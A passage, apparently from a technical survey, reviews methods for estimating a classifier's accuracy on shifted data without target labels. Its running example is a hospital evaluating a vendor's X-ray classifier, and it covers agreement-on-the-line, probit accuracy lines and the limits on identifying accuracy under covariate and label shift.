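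Redyuk, Schelter and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Validate the Predictions of Black Box Machine Learning Models*, built a regressor of this kind for people who run a model but have no training in statistics. A user or domain expert first lists the errors they expect in the data, such as missing values or extreme numbers. A program introduces those errors into copies of labelled test data and runs the model on each copy. It records the model's performance and statistics of its outputs, such as percentiles, then fits a regressor that predicts the performance from the statistics. On new data, the program raises an alert when performance seems to have dropped.

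The regressor needs only the model's outputs, not the inner layers that a feature distance requires, so it can work with a model that runs on another company's servers. The same method works for tables, text and images, provided that a program can damage the inputs without changing the correct answers.

Redyuk and colleagues tested it with a logistic regression and a neural network as the black boxes, on three datasets with four kinds of damage: missing values, outliers, swapped values and adversarial attacks, which are small changes designed to fool a model. In most cases the MAE was 0.01, or one percentage point. They left to future work both combinations of errors and kinds of shift that the regressor was not trained on. The small error is therefore evidence that the method works when the user has correctly guessed what kind of damage will occur, which is a much easier test than moving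 the model to a new hospital.

Schelter, Rukat and Biessmann extended the work in *Learning to Validate the Predictions of Black Box Classifiers on Unseen Data* (2020). They too rely on a program that specifies typical shifts and errors, but make no explicit assumption about how the distribution will change. They report that the regressor reliably predicted performance in most cases, and that it outperformed several baselines even on data with errors that nobody had specified. That result goes beyond the workshop version, but an estimator can outperform baselines and still be far from the true accuracy. An unspecified data error is also a narrower kind of unexpected change than a different group of patients.

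The Spanish bank BBVA has since published *PerformancePredictor*, a monitoring tool that applies the same steps to models already in use, before their labels arrive. The user can supply the corruptions and percentiles, and chooses the performance measure, so the regressor can predict something other than accuracy.

Corrupted records are a poor substitute for records from a changed population when fitting a regressor, as an example in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* shows. A music-streaming service uses a model to predict which subscribers will leave. One month, the recorded activity of many users drops to zero. They may have stopped listening, so more of them will leave. Or a failed join between two database tables may have replaced their activity with zeros, even though their behaviour hasn't changed. If the recorded values are the same in both cases, the model's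 outputs and any summary of them are the same too. But the model's accuracy can differ, because different numbers of users leave. A regressor fitted to records from the failed join would give the same estimate in both cases, and that estimate would suit only the failed join.

*Performance Prediction Under Dataset Shift* (2022) examines how much the choice of summary matters for tabular data. On ten datasets, it compares performance predictors that are trained on synthetic perturbations and then applied to new domains. Predictors based on shift-detection measures did not generalize well to those domains, and models the paper calls error predictors were consistently better.

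### Predicting rotations

Another approach gives the network a second task that needs no human labelling. Deng, Gould and Zheng (2021) use rotation prediction in *What Does Rotation Prediction Tell Us about Classifier Accuracy under Varying Testing Environments?*. A program turns each image by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, and the network predicts which turn it applied. Because the program sets the rotation, rotation accuracy can be measured on unlabelled target images. If the features have become less useful, the network should get worse at both rotation prediction and classification.

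A network might predict 90% of the rotations and 60% of the classes correctly, or the reverse, so a regression fitted to labelled shifted datasets has to convert rotation accuracy into classification accuracy. Without that regression, rotation accuracy can at most rank target datasets from easy to hard.

In the original design, the network's weights adjust to help solve the rotation task. Guillory and colleagues tested a simpler variant that leaves the classifier unchanged and trains only a linear model on its features to predict the rotation. It was the only fitted method in their comparison that estimated accuracy on held-out corruptions less well than AC did. This doesn't settle how well the original works, since features trained without the rotation task may carry little information about rotation. But the variant is closer to what a buyer could do. A hospital evaluating a vendor's finished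 classifier can't retrain it for a second task, because that would change the classifier being evaluated.

The rotation task also needs images with an obvious right way up, such as most photographs of dogs. A tissue slide has no right way up, and a handwritten 0 looks much the same upside down. On such images, rotation accuracy may be low from the start and a poor guide to the classifier's accuracy.

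### Confidence and the spread of predictions

A classifier can make confident errors that are visible in its predictions across a whole dataset. Under a shift, the features of many classes may clump together, so the network puts nearly everything into a few classes. If a target contains equal numbers of dogs, boats and buses and the network confidently calls almost all of them buses, AC is high but accuracy is about a third. Deng and colleagues therefore combine confidence with dispersity, how evenly the predictions are spread over the classes.

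Both properties are visible in the prediction matrix P, a table with one row for each of the n inputs and one column for each of the k classes. Each row contains the classifier's probabilities for that input. The best summary in their tests was the nuclear norm, which is the sum of the matrix's singular values, scaled to have a maximum of 1:

score = ‖P‖* / √(min(n, k) × n)

The singular values measure how far the rows of the matrix extend in several perpendicular directions. Their squares add up to the sum of all the squared probabilities, which is larger when the classifier is more confident. For a given sum of squares, the plain sum is greatest when the singular values are equal, which requires the predictions to be spread over many classes. A high score therefore needs both confidence and dispersity. Four images and two classes are enough to show the difference from AC:

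| Predictions | AC | Nuclear norm score |
|---|---|---|
| Two images certainly in class A, two certainly in class B | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| All four images certainly in class A | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Every image split evenly between A and B | 0.50 | 0.50 |

If there are two classes with two images each, a classifier that puts all four images in class A is 50% accurate but has a score of 0.71. Converting the score into an accuracy therefore requires a regression on labelled shifted data.

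Deng and colleagues fitted a straight line between accuracy and each of 12 such summaries on corrupted datasets, after rescaling both axes. On CUB-200, a set of photographs of 200 bird species, the nuclear norm had an average R² of 0.989 over three classifiers, compared with 0.772 for AC. The gap was wider for ConvNeXt, a modern image classifier, on ImageNet-C, where the nuclear norm had 0.967 and AC had 0.543. It was much smaller on corruptions that take the depth of a scene into account, such as fog that thickens with distance, where the nuclear norm averaged 0.975 and AC averaged 0.956. A thresholded version of confidence did better than either on these corruptions, with 0.985.

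These figures show how well the lines fit the corrupted datasets, not how large the errors are on new data. Deng and colleagues also plot real datasets against the lines. For the classifiers shown, those datasets fall close to the nuclear-norm lines, so the nuclear norm may well transfer better than confidence alone.

Dispersity can mislead when classes are imbalanced, because accurate predictions should then be uneven too. Deng and colleagues tested this by removing images from ImageNet-C so that some classes became much rarer than others, while keeping the lines they had fitted to balanced data. AC and DoC stayed closely related to accuracy throughout. The nuclear norm remained reliable under mild imbalance but became less so when the rarest class had fewer than 40% as many images as the most common one.

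Medical data are often far more unbalanced than that. In Zech and colleagues' study, the rate of pneumonia was 34.2% in the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% in those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). At those rates, a flawless, fully confident classifier would have a nuclear norm score of 0.99 on the Mount Sinai images and 0.78 on the NIH images. A regressor fitted to damaged copies of the Mount Sinai images would predict lower accuracy on the NIH images because of the lower score, although the classifier had made no mistakes. Deng and colleagues suggest adjusting the summaries for the true class proportions where these are known or can be estimated.

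### Ranking without a regression

Someone who only wants to choose between classifiers doesn't need an accuracy estimate for each one. Deng and colleagues computed the same summaries for many classifiers on one unlabelled target and ranked the classifiers by them. This requires no fitted line or labelled shifted data. A hospital could use the ranking to judge which of two classifiers is probably better on its X-rays, but not whether either is good enough to use.

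Across six ImageNet targets, the ranking by nuclear norm had an average Spearman correlation of 0.935 with the true ranking, compared with 0.809 for AC. Direct DoC did as well as the nuclear norm. The subtraction in DoC matters here because classifiers differ in how overconfident they are on source data, and it corrects each one for its own bias. The correction worked best on ImageNet-V2, where it raised the correlation from 0.709 for AC to 0.988. ImageNet-V2 closely resembles ImageNet, so each classifier's overconfidence probably changes little between the two datasets.

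The correction didn't help on Camelyon17, where the classifier has to detect tumours in tissue slides. The researchers ranked 45 models on slides from outside the source distribution, and the correlation was 0.772 for the nuclear norm, 0.192 for AC and 0.046 for DoC, which is little better than a random order.

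## Can accuracy on familiar data predict accuracy on shifted data across many models?

The many-models design predicts a classifier's target accuracy from its source accuracy, which the developer has usually measured already. It does not use distances or confidences, which describe how one classifier responds to a new dataset.

Researchers first saw that accuracy on familiar data might predict accuracy on shifted data when they rebuilt popular test sets, such as ImageNet's, from newly collected images. Classifiers scored lower on the new images, but their scores on the old set predicted their new scores almost perfectly. To learn how far this pattern extends, Miller and colleagues evaluated more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers and random forests to modern neural networks. They used five source datasets: CIFAR-10, ImageNet, satellite images (FMoW), wildlife photographs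 from camera traps (iWildCam) and rendered images of objects (YCB-Objects).

### A straight line on the probit scale

Miller and colleagues plot each model as a point, after converting both of its accuracies with the probit transform, written Φ⁻¹. For an accuracy p, Φ⁻¹(p) is the position on a standard bell curve that has a share p of the area to its left. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes about 2. The fitted line is

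Φ⁻¹(target accuracy) = a × Φ⁻¹(source accuracy) + b

Suppose a vendor's line for a certain hospital has a slope a of 0.9 and an intercept b of −0.4. These are invented values, but they show how the conversion works:

| Source accuracy | Probit of source accuracy | 0.9 × probit − 0.4 | Estimated target accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.84 | 0.36 | 64% |
| 95% | 1.64 | 1.08 | 86% |
| 99% | 2.33 | 1.69 | 95% |

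The weakest model loses 16 points, the middle one 9 and the best one about 4. A straight line through the raw percentages could not fit all three, and if extended far enough it would predict accuracies below zero or above 100%. A line on the probit scale never predicts accuracies outside that range, because the scale itself has no upper or lower limit.

Miller and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason for the scale. Imagine two equally common classes whose inputs scatter evenly in all directions, with spread σ, around the centres μ and −μ. A linear classifier with weights θ then satisfies

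Φ⁻¹(source accuracy) = θᵀμ / (σ‖θ‖)

The right-hand side is a signal-to-noise ratio. It is the distance between the two classes in the classifier's scores, divided by the spread of the scores within a class. If a shift multiplies the distance between the class centres by α and the spread by γ, it multiplies this ratio by α/γ for every classifier, so all the classifiers fall on one line with slope α/γ. The theory also allows the shift to move the centres in a random direction. With many features, that direction is almost perpendicular to the one that any given classifier uses, so the classifiers stay close to the line.

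This theory covers only linear classifiers and highly idealized data. It also predicts a line through zero, so a model with 50% accuracy on source data would also have 50% accuracy on the target. Real lines have other intercepts, so the theory explains why the relationship is linear better than it explains how much accuracy drops.

### Where the line holds and where it breaks

The fits were often extremely close. R² was 0.997 for 1,060 CIFAR-10 models tested on CIFAR-10.2, a newly collected imitation of CIFAR-10. It was 0.996 for 219 ImageNet models on ImageNet-V2 and 0.990 for CIFAR-10 models on images with artificial fog. It was 0.984 for models tested on satellite images taken some years after the training images, with each model scored on the region of the world where it was least accurate.

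Miller and colleagues then varied model size, training length and the amount of training data, using as little as 1% of CIFAR-10. These changes only moved models along the line. A developer who improves a model in these ways can therefore reuse a line fitted to earlier models.

On the tissue slides of Camelyon17, however, the models' accuracies did not follow a clear line, even after the researchers averaged ten training runs of each model. Synthetic corruption can also weaken the linear relationship. When the researchers added Gaussian noise to CIFAR-10 images, R² was only 0.44. It rose to 0.93 when they gave the noise the same covariance as the images, making it strongest in the directions in which the images vary most. This fits the theory, because such noise lowers every linear classifier's signal-to-noise ratio by the same factor. Ordinary noise is equally strong in all directions, so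 it does more damage to classifiers that rely on directions in which images vary little.

Pretraining can put a model on a different line. Many developers fine-tune a network, meaning they take one already trained on a large general collection and train it further on their own task. On satellite images, networks pretrained on ImageNet followed the same line as networks trained from scratch. On the camera-trap photographs they followed a different one, with an R² of 0.881 compared with 0.536 for networks trained from scratch. Miller and colleagues conjecture that pretraining on ImageNet helps a network handle varied camera angles, which is useful for new camera traps but not for satellite images, which are always taken from directly above. A hospital could not assume that a fine-tuned X-ray classifier belongs on a line fitted to older classifiers.

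Fitting a and b also requires target labels, although one labelled set is enough for any number of models. Finding the slope and intercept without labels would make the line far more useful.

### Finding the line from agreement

Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found a way to do this with neural networks. They measure agreement, the share of inputs on which two networks predict the same class. This requires no labels, so they can calculate it on both source and target data. They plot each pair of networks as a point, with source agreement on one axis and target agreement on the other, again on the probit scale.

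Across more than 20 shifts, "Agreement-on-the-Line" found that when networks' accuracies on source and shifted data lie on a straight line, the agreement between pairs of networks does too, with nearly the same slope and intercept. When accuracy showed no clear line, neither did agreement. The simpler of the paper's two methods, ALine-S, fits a line to the agreements and applies it to each network's source accuracy to predict its accuracy on shifted data.

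The better method, ALine-D, also uses how much a particular network agrees with the others on the target. Let S₁ and S₂ be the source accuracies of two networks, T₁ and T₂ their unknown target accuracies, and G_S and G_T their agreement on source and target data, all on the probit scale. If the two lines coincide, the intercept cancels and leaves

(T₁ + T₂)/2 = G_T + a × [(S₁ + S₂)/2 − G_S]

Suppose two networks are each 95% accurate on source data and agree on 94% of source inputs and 84% of target inputs. With a slope of 0.9, the right-hand side is 0.99 + 0.9 × (1.64 − 1.55) = 1.07, which corresponds to a target accuracy of about 86%. One pair gives only an average for its two networks. Three networks form three pairs, enough to solve for each network separately. With more networks, ALine-D finds the best overall fit.

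Baek and colleagues report these results for six natural shifts:

| Target | Accuracy line: slope (R²) | Agreement line: slope (R²) | MAE of ALine-D (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.842 (0.999) | 0.857 (0.997) | 1.11 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 0.768 (0.999) | 0.839 (0.996) | 3.93 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.946 (0.997) | 0.972 (0.993) | 2.06 |
| Satellite images (FMoW) | 0.952 (0.998) | 0.954 (0.995) | 1.30 |
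| Tissue slides (Camelyon17) | 0.373 (0.263) | 0.381 (0.226) | 5.47 |
| Camera traps (iWildCam) | 0.700 (0.738) | 0.411 (0.424) | 4.95 |

The low R² values for agreement on the last two targets are useful because a user could see them without any labels and would know to distrust the estimates. Few other estimators give such a warning. Even so, ALine-D's error on the tissue slides was less than half that of average thresholded confidence (ATC), which counts the target examples whose confidence exceeds a threshold set on source data. On the camera-trap photographs, plain average confidence had an MAE of 4.46, slightly better than ALine-D's.

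The error can also be larger than expected without any warning. Baek and colleagues report that their method's error is 2 points or less when agreement is linear, but on CIFAR-10.2 agreement was almost perfectly linear and the error was nearly 4 points. The agreement line was noticeably steeper than the accuracy line, but a user without labels would have seen only the agreement line and had no reason for concern.

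Baek and colleagues observed that the slopes match but have not proved that they must. For random forests, kernel machines and other classifiers that aren't neural networks, agreement often fell on a line too, but its slope and intercept differed from those of accuracy. The slopes also match only if the networks make sufficiently different mistakes. If several networks learn the same misleading cue, they will agree on wrong answers on the target data, and their agreement will make them look accurate.

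A hospital with one vendor's classifier may not have three networks to compare. Baek and colleagues show that copies saved at different stages of one training run can be compared instead. The resulting accuracy predictions had MAEs of 2.19 points on CIFAR-10.1 and 3.61 on ImageNet-V2, somewhat worse than with independently trained networks. The vendor would have to supply the copies, or at least their predictions, but would not need any of the hospital's labels.

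### Agreement among fine-tuned models

Shared mistakes are a particular worry with foundation models, which are large networks trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks. Developers often fine-tune them only lightly, so copies made from the same base may remain almost identical.

*Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) compares three ways of making such copies differ: giving each copy a new final layer with random starting values, showing each the training examples in a different order, and training each on a different random tenth of the data. The researchers tried these on CLIP, a model that links images with text, and on two small language models, GPT-2 Medium and OPT-125M.

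Only the random final layers reliably produced matching lines. With the other two methods, the copies agreed too much on the target, so the agreement line lay close to the diagonal, where target and source agreement are equal. A user who trusted that line would conclude that the shift had barely reduced accuracy.

On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the average error in predicted accuracy, as a percentage of the true accuracy, was 14.64% with random final layers, 37.01% with reordered data and 35.85% with different subsets. For a model that is 60% accurate, an error of 14.64% is about 9 percentage points. On questions about Reddit posts, measured by F1 score instead of accuracy, the errors were 3.48%, 9.59% and 13.94%. Agreement is therefore a workable method for fine-tuned models, but its success depends on a detail of training that a buyer can't see.

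Mixing copies made from different foundation models is another way to get varied mistakes. This worked for the language tasks, where models with different pretraining still followed a common line. Mixing image models is riskier, because earlier work found that models with the same source accuracy can have different target accuracies if they were pretrained on different image collections.

Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) later tested many more kinds of shift in *ODP-Bench*, comparing ten estimators, including agreement, on 29 shifted datasets with 1,444 trained models. They found that most of the estimators do well on programmed corruptions but generally fail on natural shifts. This finding is about the estimators as a group, not agreement in particular, but it suggests that the close imitations of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet on which agreement did well are unusually easy cases.

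### Does the choice of test data produce the line?

An upward line means that models with higher source accuracy also have higher target accuracy. The line could slope downward if models gain source accuracy from a spurious correlation, which is a cue that goes with the class in the source data but has no stable connection to it. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* gives the example of training photographs in which cows usually stand on grass and camels on sand. A model can gain source accuracy by using the background, but if the target shows cows on sand, the models that use the background most will do worst.

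Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that the usual target sets don't contain the changes in spurious correlations that would do harm, so even models that rely on those correlations look robust. In their view, the upward lines so common on benchmarks are therefore poor evidence that spurious correlations seldom cause trouble in practice, though some researchers had drawn that conclusion from them.

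The choice of models also matters. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Teney and colleagues (2023) tested a more varied selection of models and found that, in a fraction of real datasets, the relation between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on shifted data was something other than strongly upward. Testing only models that use the same cues to the same degree can't show what happens when a model relies more heavily on one of them.

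In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show that noisy training data combined with nuisance features, which are details irrelevant to the class, can also be enough to make the correlation negative. Roughly, a model can fit a mislabelled example by giving weight to irrelevant details. This may lower accuracy only slightly on source data but much more on a target where those details are different. For linear classifiers, Sanyal and colleagues prove a lower bound on target error and identify when noise and nuisance features make it large. Medical labels often contain mistakes, so this is a realistic risk for a hospital.

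*Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* gives the most direct evidence that the line depends on which target examples a benchmark pools together. Its researchers trained up to 4,200 models per dataset and recorded which target examples each model classified correctly. Their program, OODSelect, searched for a subset of target examples, of a chosen size, on which accuracy had the lowest possible correlation with source accuracy. They chose the subset with some of the models and measured the correlation on others, so the result isn't specific to the models used in the search.

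In a chest X-ray test, models learned from four image collections to detect whether an image shows any abnormality, and the target was a fifth collection of 71,433 images. On the full target, the correlation between source and target accuracy was 0.86. On a subset of 55,000 of those images, it was −0.60. Models with higher overall accuracy did worse on patients with certain conditions, including some that affect the lining of the lungs.

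The correlation over the whole set can still be positive because accuracy on the other 16,433 images rises steeply enough with source accuracy to outweigh the decline. Random subsets kept a strong positive correlation, and subsets of the images that models most often got wrong had a correlation near zero. Hard or badly labelled images alone therefore don't explain the reversal.

The largest subset with a clearly negative correlation made up about half of the target data for a set of online comments and a quarter for one set of wildlife photographs, but only 6% for PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. Salaudeen and colleagues wrote in the preprint that the upward line is "often" an artefact of pooling, but they wrote more cautiously in the abstract of the conference version that it "can be".

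Despite this finding, a line fitted to the whole X-ray collection can still estimate overall accuracy on that collection well, because the accuracies it predicts already include the 55,000 images. But at a hospital where most patients resemble those in the subset, the line would rank the classifiers in the wrong order, and the vendor's most accurate classifier could be a poor choice. The hospital can't use OODSelect to detect this problem in advance without labels, because the method requires knowing which target images each model classified correctly.

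### Learning from a pool of evaluated models

MetaEvaluator, which Pham and colleagues built to estimate accuracy from three dataset distances, combines the many-models and many-datasets designs. Each data point pairs a reference model with a shifted fitting set on which that model's true accuracy is known.

Training alternates between two steps. In the first, the program keeps the shared part of the regressor fixed and adjusts the list of 512 numbers that describes one reference model, so that the estimates come closer to that model's true accuracies. In the second, it keeps all the lists fixed and adjusts the shared part, using a separate portion of the labelled data. The shared part should therefore capture what the models have in common, while the lists capture how each one differs.

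Pham and colleagues drew 30,000 labelled fitting sets from their synthetic images and database questions. Adjusting the list for a new model takes only three steps on some of these sets. The program never uses the target's own labels, which Miller and colleagues' line depends on.

The separate list for each model seems important. Replacing this scheme with MAML, a standard method that adjusts the whole regressor for each new model, raised the MAE from 3.26 to 11.63 points.

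In the main tests, MetaEvaluator's MAE for five models that turn questions into database queries averaged 3.66 points, about the same as for the image classifiers, while the best competing method averaged 9.61. The targets for the query models included BIRD and Spider 2.0, two demanding collections of database questions. The paper's text doesn't name the image test sets, so it is hard to judge how far the image results apply to natural shifts. The results table lists five errors for SelfTrainEns, which estimates accuracy from agreement among specially trained networks. Those errors average 10.10 points, but the table gives their average as 11.30, and MetaEvaluator's error is lower than either figure.

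The regression's accuracy depends heavily on whether the reference pool contains models like the new one. The mean absolute error was 3.06 points when the pool covered at least three quarters of the tested network architectures, and 7.47 points when it covered less than a quarter. A hospital considering a classifier with an unusual design can therefore expect an error closer to 7 points than to 3.

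## Why can unlabelled target data not settle the accuracy?

All the regressors described so far need labelled shifted data. Even the agreement method, which uses no target labels, relies on a pattern that researchers found on labelled targets. A better summary of the target data or more unlabelled X-rays would not remove this need. Garg and colleagues prove that labelled source data and unlabelled target data are compatible with many target accuracies, unless something restricts how the data can shift.

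### What the data leave open

A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of the available kind would leave only one possible value for it. Garg and colleagues assume the best case, in which we know the complete source distribution of inputs and labels, p_s(x, y), and the complete target distribution of inputs, p_t(x). We still don't know p_t(y|x), the probability of each label given a target input. They state in Proposition 1 that, without further assumptions, target accuracy is identifiable if and only if p_s(x, y) and p_t(x) uniquely determine p_t(y|x).

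The "if" half holds because anyone who knows the chance of each label at each input can calculate how often a classifier errs on that input, then average over the target inputs.

For the "only if" half, suppose the labels are 0 and 1 and two different versions of p_t(y|x) fit the data. We can build a classifier that predicts 0 wherever label 1 is more likely under the first version than under the second, and 1 wherever it is less likely. This classifier errs more often under the first version at all of these inputs, and equally often everywhere else. Its overall accuracy is therefore lower under the first version, although the source data and the target inputs are the same under both.

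The proposition is about estimating the accuracy of any classifier. A hospital has only one, so it needs a slightly weaker condition, which is that every labelling consistent with the data gives that classifier the same accuracy. This can happen by coincidence, but the hospital would have no way of knowing when it had.

Therefore, if nothing is assumed about the classifier, no method of estimating accuracy works for every kind of shift (Corollary 1). An estimator returns the same answer for the same data, so if two different accuracies fit the data, it must be wrong about at least one of them. This applies to average confidence, DoC and the Fréchet distance, because all three are calculated using only the classifier, the source data and the target inputs.

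The same limit applies to related tasks. Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, study classifiers that return a set of plausible labels instead of one. They construct two targets with identical inputs, but in one group of those inputs, a certain class appears only in the second target. A rule that uses no target labels must include that class in its sets for the group, in case the second target is the real one. If the first is real, those sets are needlessly large. More unlabelled inputs improve the estimate of p_t(x) but don't help to choose between the two targets. *Beyond Discrepancy* (2024) gives an example in which a learner must decide which of two features to rely on. No amount of labelled source data and unlabelled target data settles the choice, because the source and target differ only in how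 their inputs are labelled.

The same gap appears in the standard upper bound on target error, which Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, sets out as a sum of three terms:

target error ≤ source error + λ + discrepancy

Source labels are enough to measure the source error. The discrepancy compares how often the classifier disagrees with other classifiers on target inputs and on source inputs, so it requires no labels. The remaining term, λ, is the lowest combined source and target error that any single classifier in a chosen family achieves, and in general nobody can estimate it without target labels. Stavropoulos shows how to remove the source-error term by training the classifier differently, but this does not remove λ.

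### One set of unlabelled data, two accuracies

Either of two common assumptions about the shift is enough to identify the accuracy. Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes but the probability of each label at a given input stays the same, so p_t(y|x) = p_s(y|x). Under label shift, the distribution of labels changes but the distribution of inputs within each label stays the same, so p_t(x|y) = p_s(x|y).

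A small invented example shows how much the choice between them matters. Suppose X-rays come in only two kinds, clear (a) and cloudy (b), which are equally common in the source. The probability of pneumonia (label 1) is 0.1 for a clear X-ray and 0.8 for a cloudy one. The classifier predicts "no pneumonia" for every clear X-ray and "pneumonia" for every cloudy one. It is therefore wrong on 10% of clear X-rays and 20% of cloudy ones, so its source error is 15%. At the new hospital, 80% of the X-rays are cloudy.

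Under covariate shift, the error rate for each kind of X-ray stays the same and only the weights change:

0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.18

Label shift takes one more step, because the share of patients with pneumonia at the new hospital is unknown. In the source, 45% of patients have pneumonia. Of these, 8/9 have cloudy X-rays, compared with 2/11 of the healthy patients. If q is the share with pneumonia at the new hospital, it must produce the observed 80% of cloudy X-rays:

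(8/9)q + (2/11)(1 − q) = 0.8

This gives q ≈ 0.874. The classifier misses the 1/9 of pneumonia patients whose X-rays are clear and raises a false alarm for the 2/11 of healthy patients whose X-rays are cloudy:

0.874 × 1/9 + 0.126 × 2/11 = 0.12

In numbers of patients per 1,000 X-rays, the three cases look like this:

| | Clear, pneumonia (missed) | Clear, healthy | Cloudy, pneumonia | Cloudy, healthy (false alarm) | Errors |
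|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 50 | 450 | 400 | 100 | 150 |
| Target under covariate shift | 20 | 180 | 640 | 160 | 180 |
| Target under label shift | 97 | 103 | 777 | 23 | 120 |

In both targets the hospital sees 200 clear X-rays and 800 cloudy ones, but the classifier's accuracy is 82% in one and 88% in the other. Accuracy was 85% in the source, so the hospital can't tell from the unlabelled data whether it rose or fell. If the hospital makes neither assumption, every accuracy from 0% to 100% is possible.

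Good calibration on source data doesn't help. Suppose the classifier's confidence is 90% on clear X-rays and 80% on cloudy ones, and that these match its accuracy on each type in the source data. Its average confidence at the new hospital is 82% whichever shift has occurred. Treating that figure as the accuracy assumes covariate shift. According to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, performance estimation methods commonly make this assumption.

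Covariate shift isn't obviously the right assumption for a hospital. *Doubly Flexible Estimation under Label Shift* (2023) associates covariate shift with problems in which the inputs cause the label, and label shift with problems in which the label causes the inputs, as diseases cause symptoms. Pneumonia causes the cloudy patch on an X-ray, so label shift seems more natural, and the share of images labelled as pneumonia did differ greatly between the collections that Zech and colleagues compared. But label shift also assumes that the inputs within each label stay the same, and a different scanner can change how pneumonia looks, so a move between hospitals may satisfy neither assumption.

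When one of the assumptions does hold, an estimator can get the accuracy right by reweighting the labelled source examples to match the target. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) extends this to sources where only a selected part of the examples have labels, provided covariate shift and some further assumptions hold. *A Primer on Domain Adaptation* (2020) points out that under covariate shift the change in the mix of inputs is visible in the target data, whereas under label shift the change in the mix of labels is hidden and has to be inferred, as with q above.

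Covariate shift also helps only if every kind of input in the target occurs in the source. If the new hospital had a third kind of X-ray, knowing that its label chances hadn't changed would be useless, because nobody had measured them. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) collects related results about training a classifier for the target, which show that the trained classifier's error can exceed one half with high probability even when covariate shift holds and the two sets of inputs are close together.

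### Do the two assumptions always disagree?

Garg and colleagues illustrate their corollary with two classes whose inputs follow bell curves of equal width. Their claim that every classifier's error under covariate shift differs from its error under label shift is too strong, because a simple case contradicts it.

Suppose the curves are centred at −1 and 1, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the classes are equally common in the source. The classifier predicts one class for inputs below 0 and the other for inputs above 0. Under label shift, it is wrong on 15.9% of each class, so its error is 15.9% for any mixture of the two. Under covariate shift, its chance of being wrong depends only on the input's distance from 0. Both classes have the same distribution of distances, so the error is again 15.9% for any mixture.

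The claim seems to come from a wrong sign in the paper's appendix. Let φ₁ and φ₂ be the two bell curves, and let α and β be the first class's share of the source and of the target. With the sign corrected, the difference between the errors is

E_covariate − E_label = (α − β) × (∫₁ φ₁φ₂/p_s dx − ∫₀ φ₁φ₂/p_s dx)

where ∫₁ covers the inputs that the classifier puts in the second class and ∫₀ covers those it puts in the first. The integrals measure how much the two curves overlap on each side of the classifier's threshold. If the overlap is the same on both sides, the errors are equal however much the mixture changes.

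The corollary still holds because it needs only one classifier for which the errors differ, and the X-ray example provides one. Most thresholds in the bell-curve example would also work. For example, with the threshold at 1 and 80% of the target in the second class, the error is about 29.5% under covariate shift and 40.5% under label shift.

### What labelled shifted data add

A developer who doesn't know which assumption to make can look at what happened in earlier shifts. Suppose the developer has two labelled fitting sets, in which 60% and 70% of the X-rays are cloudy. DoC rises by 1 point for every extra 10% of cloudy X-rays, but the accuracies depend on how the fitting sets came about:

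| Cloudy X-rays | DoC (points) | Accuracy if fitting sets and target are covariate shifts | Accuracy if they are label shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (source) | 0 | 85% | 85% |
| 60% (fitting set) | 1 | 84% | 86% |
| 70% (fitting set) | 2 | 83% | 87% |
| 80% (target) | 3 | 82% | 88% |

A regressor fitted to the covariate shifts predicts that accuracy falls by 1 point for each point of DoC, while one fitted to the label shifts predicts that it rises by 1 point. Each fits its own data perfectly, and each gives the right estimate if the target shifted in the same way as the fitting sets. If the target shifted in the other way, the estimate is off by 6 points. A perfect fit does not rule out this error, because it reflects only the shifts in the fitting sets.

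With labelled shifted data, the developer assumes that the same value of the summary goes with the same accuracy under the new shift as under the shifts in the fitting sets. This replaces the assumption about which part of the distribution stayed the same.

This assumption is often more practical, because a fitting set can come from a shift that is neither a covariate shift nor a label shift, and the regression still works if the target changed in a similar way. The developer can partly test the assumption by leaving one kind of shift out of the fitting and predicting accuracy on it, but only for shifts where the developer already has labels. For the new target, the hospital can check whether the summary lies within the range of the fitting sets, but not whether the summary still has the same relation to accuracy.

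Garg and colleagues object to these regressors because the relation between a summary and accuracy can vary greatly with the nature of the shift. They found that this relation differed between familiar and new subgroups on the BREEDS benchmark.

When Guillory and colleagues fitted the DoC regressor to natural shifts instead of corruptions, its MAE on ImageNet-A fell from 39 to 29 points. The classifiers and the target were the same, so the improvement came from the fitting sets alone. The error is still far too large to be useful, probably because ordinary natural shifts don't closely resemble ImageNet-A's deliberately difficult photographs either.

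### Counting shifts instead of images

Each fitting set contributes one data point to the regression, and adding images to the set only makes that data point more precise. With 10,000 images and a true accuracy of 80%, the measured accuracy has a standard error of 0.4 percentage points. A million images would reduce it to 0.04. Suppose that accuracy on different kinds of shift typically lies 5 percentage points above or below the fitted line. The total spread around the line would then fall from 5.02 percentage points to 5.00, so labelling a hundred times as many images would barely reduce it. Estimating how much accuracy varies between kinds of shift requires fitting sets from more kinds of shift.

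Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025), in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, make a similar distinction for training classifiers. They separate the usual count of data points from the number of domains, such as hospitals, that a learner must sample to do well on nearly all new ones. They call this number of domains the domain sample complexity. It depends partly on how varied the domains are, and can be very small when they are much alike. They assume that the observed and new domains are random draws from the same population. Their theorems don't cover accuracy regressors, but a regressor faces the same problem because it also has to apply what it learned on some domains to others.

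The 95 corrupted copies of ImageNet's validation set look like a large sample of shifts. They come from 19 types of corruption at five strengths each, and light fog and heavy fog are hardly two independent observations. A standard formula for clustered samples gives a rough idea of the loss:

effective number = k × m / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

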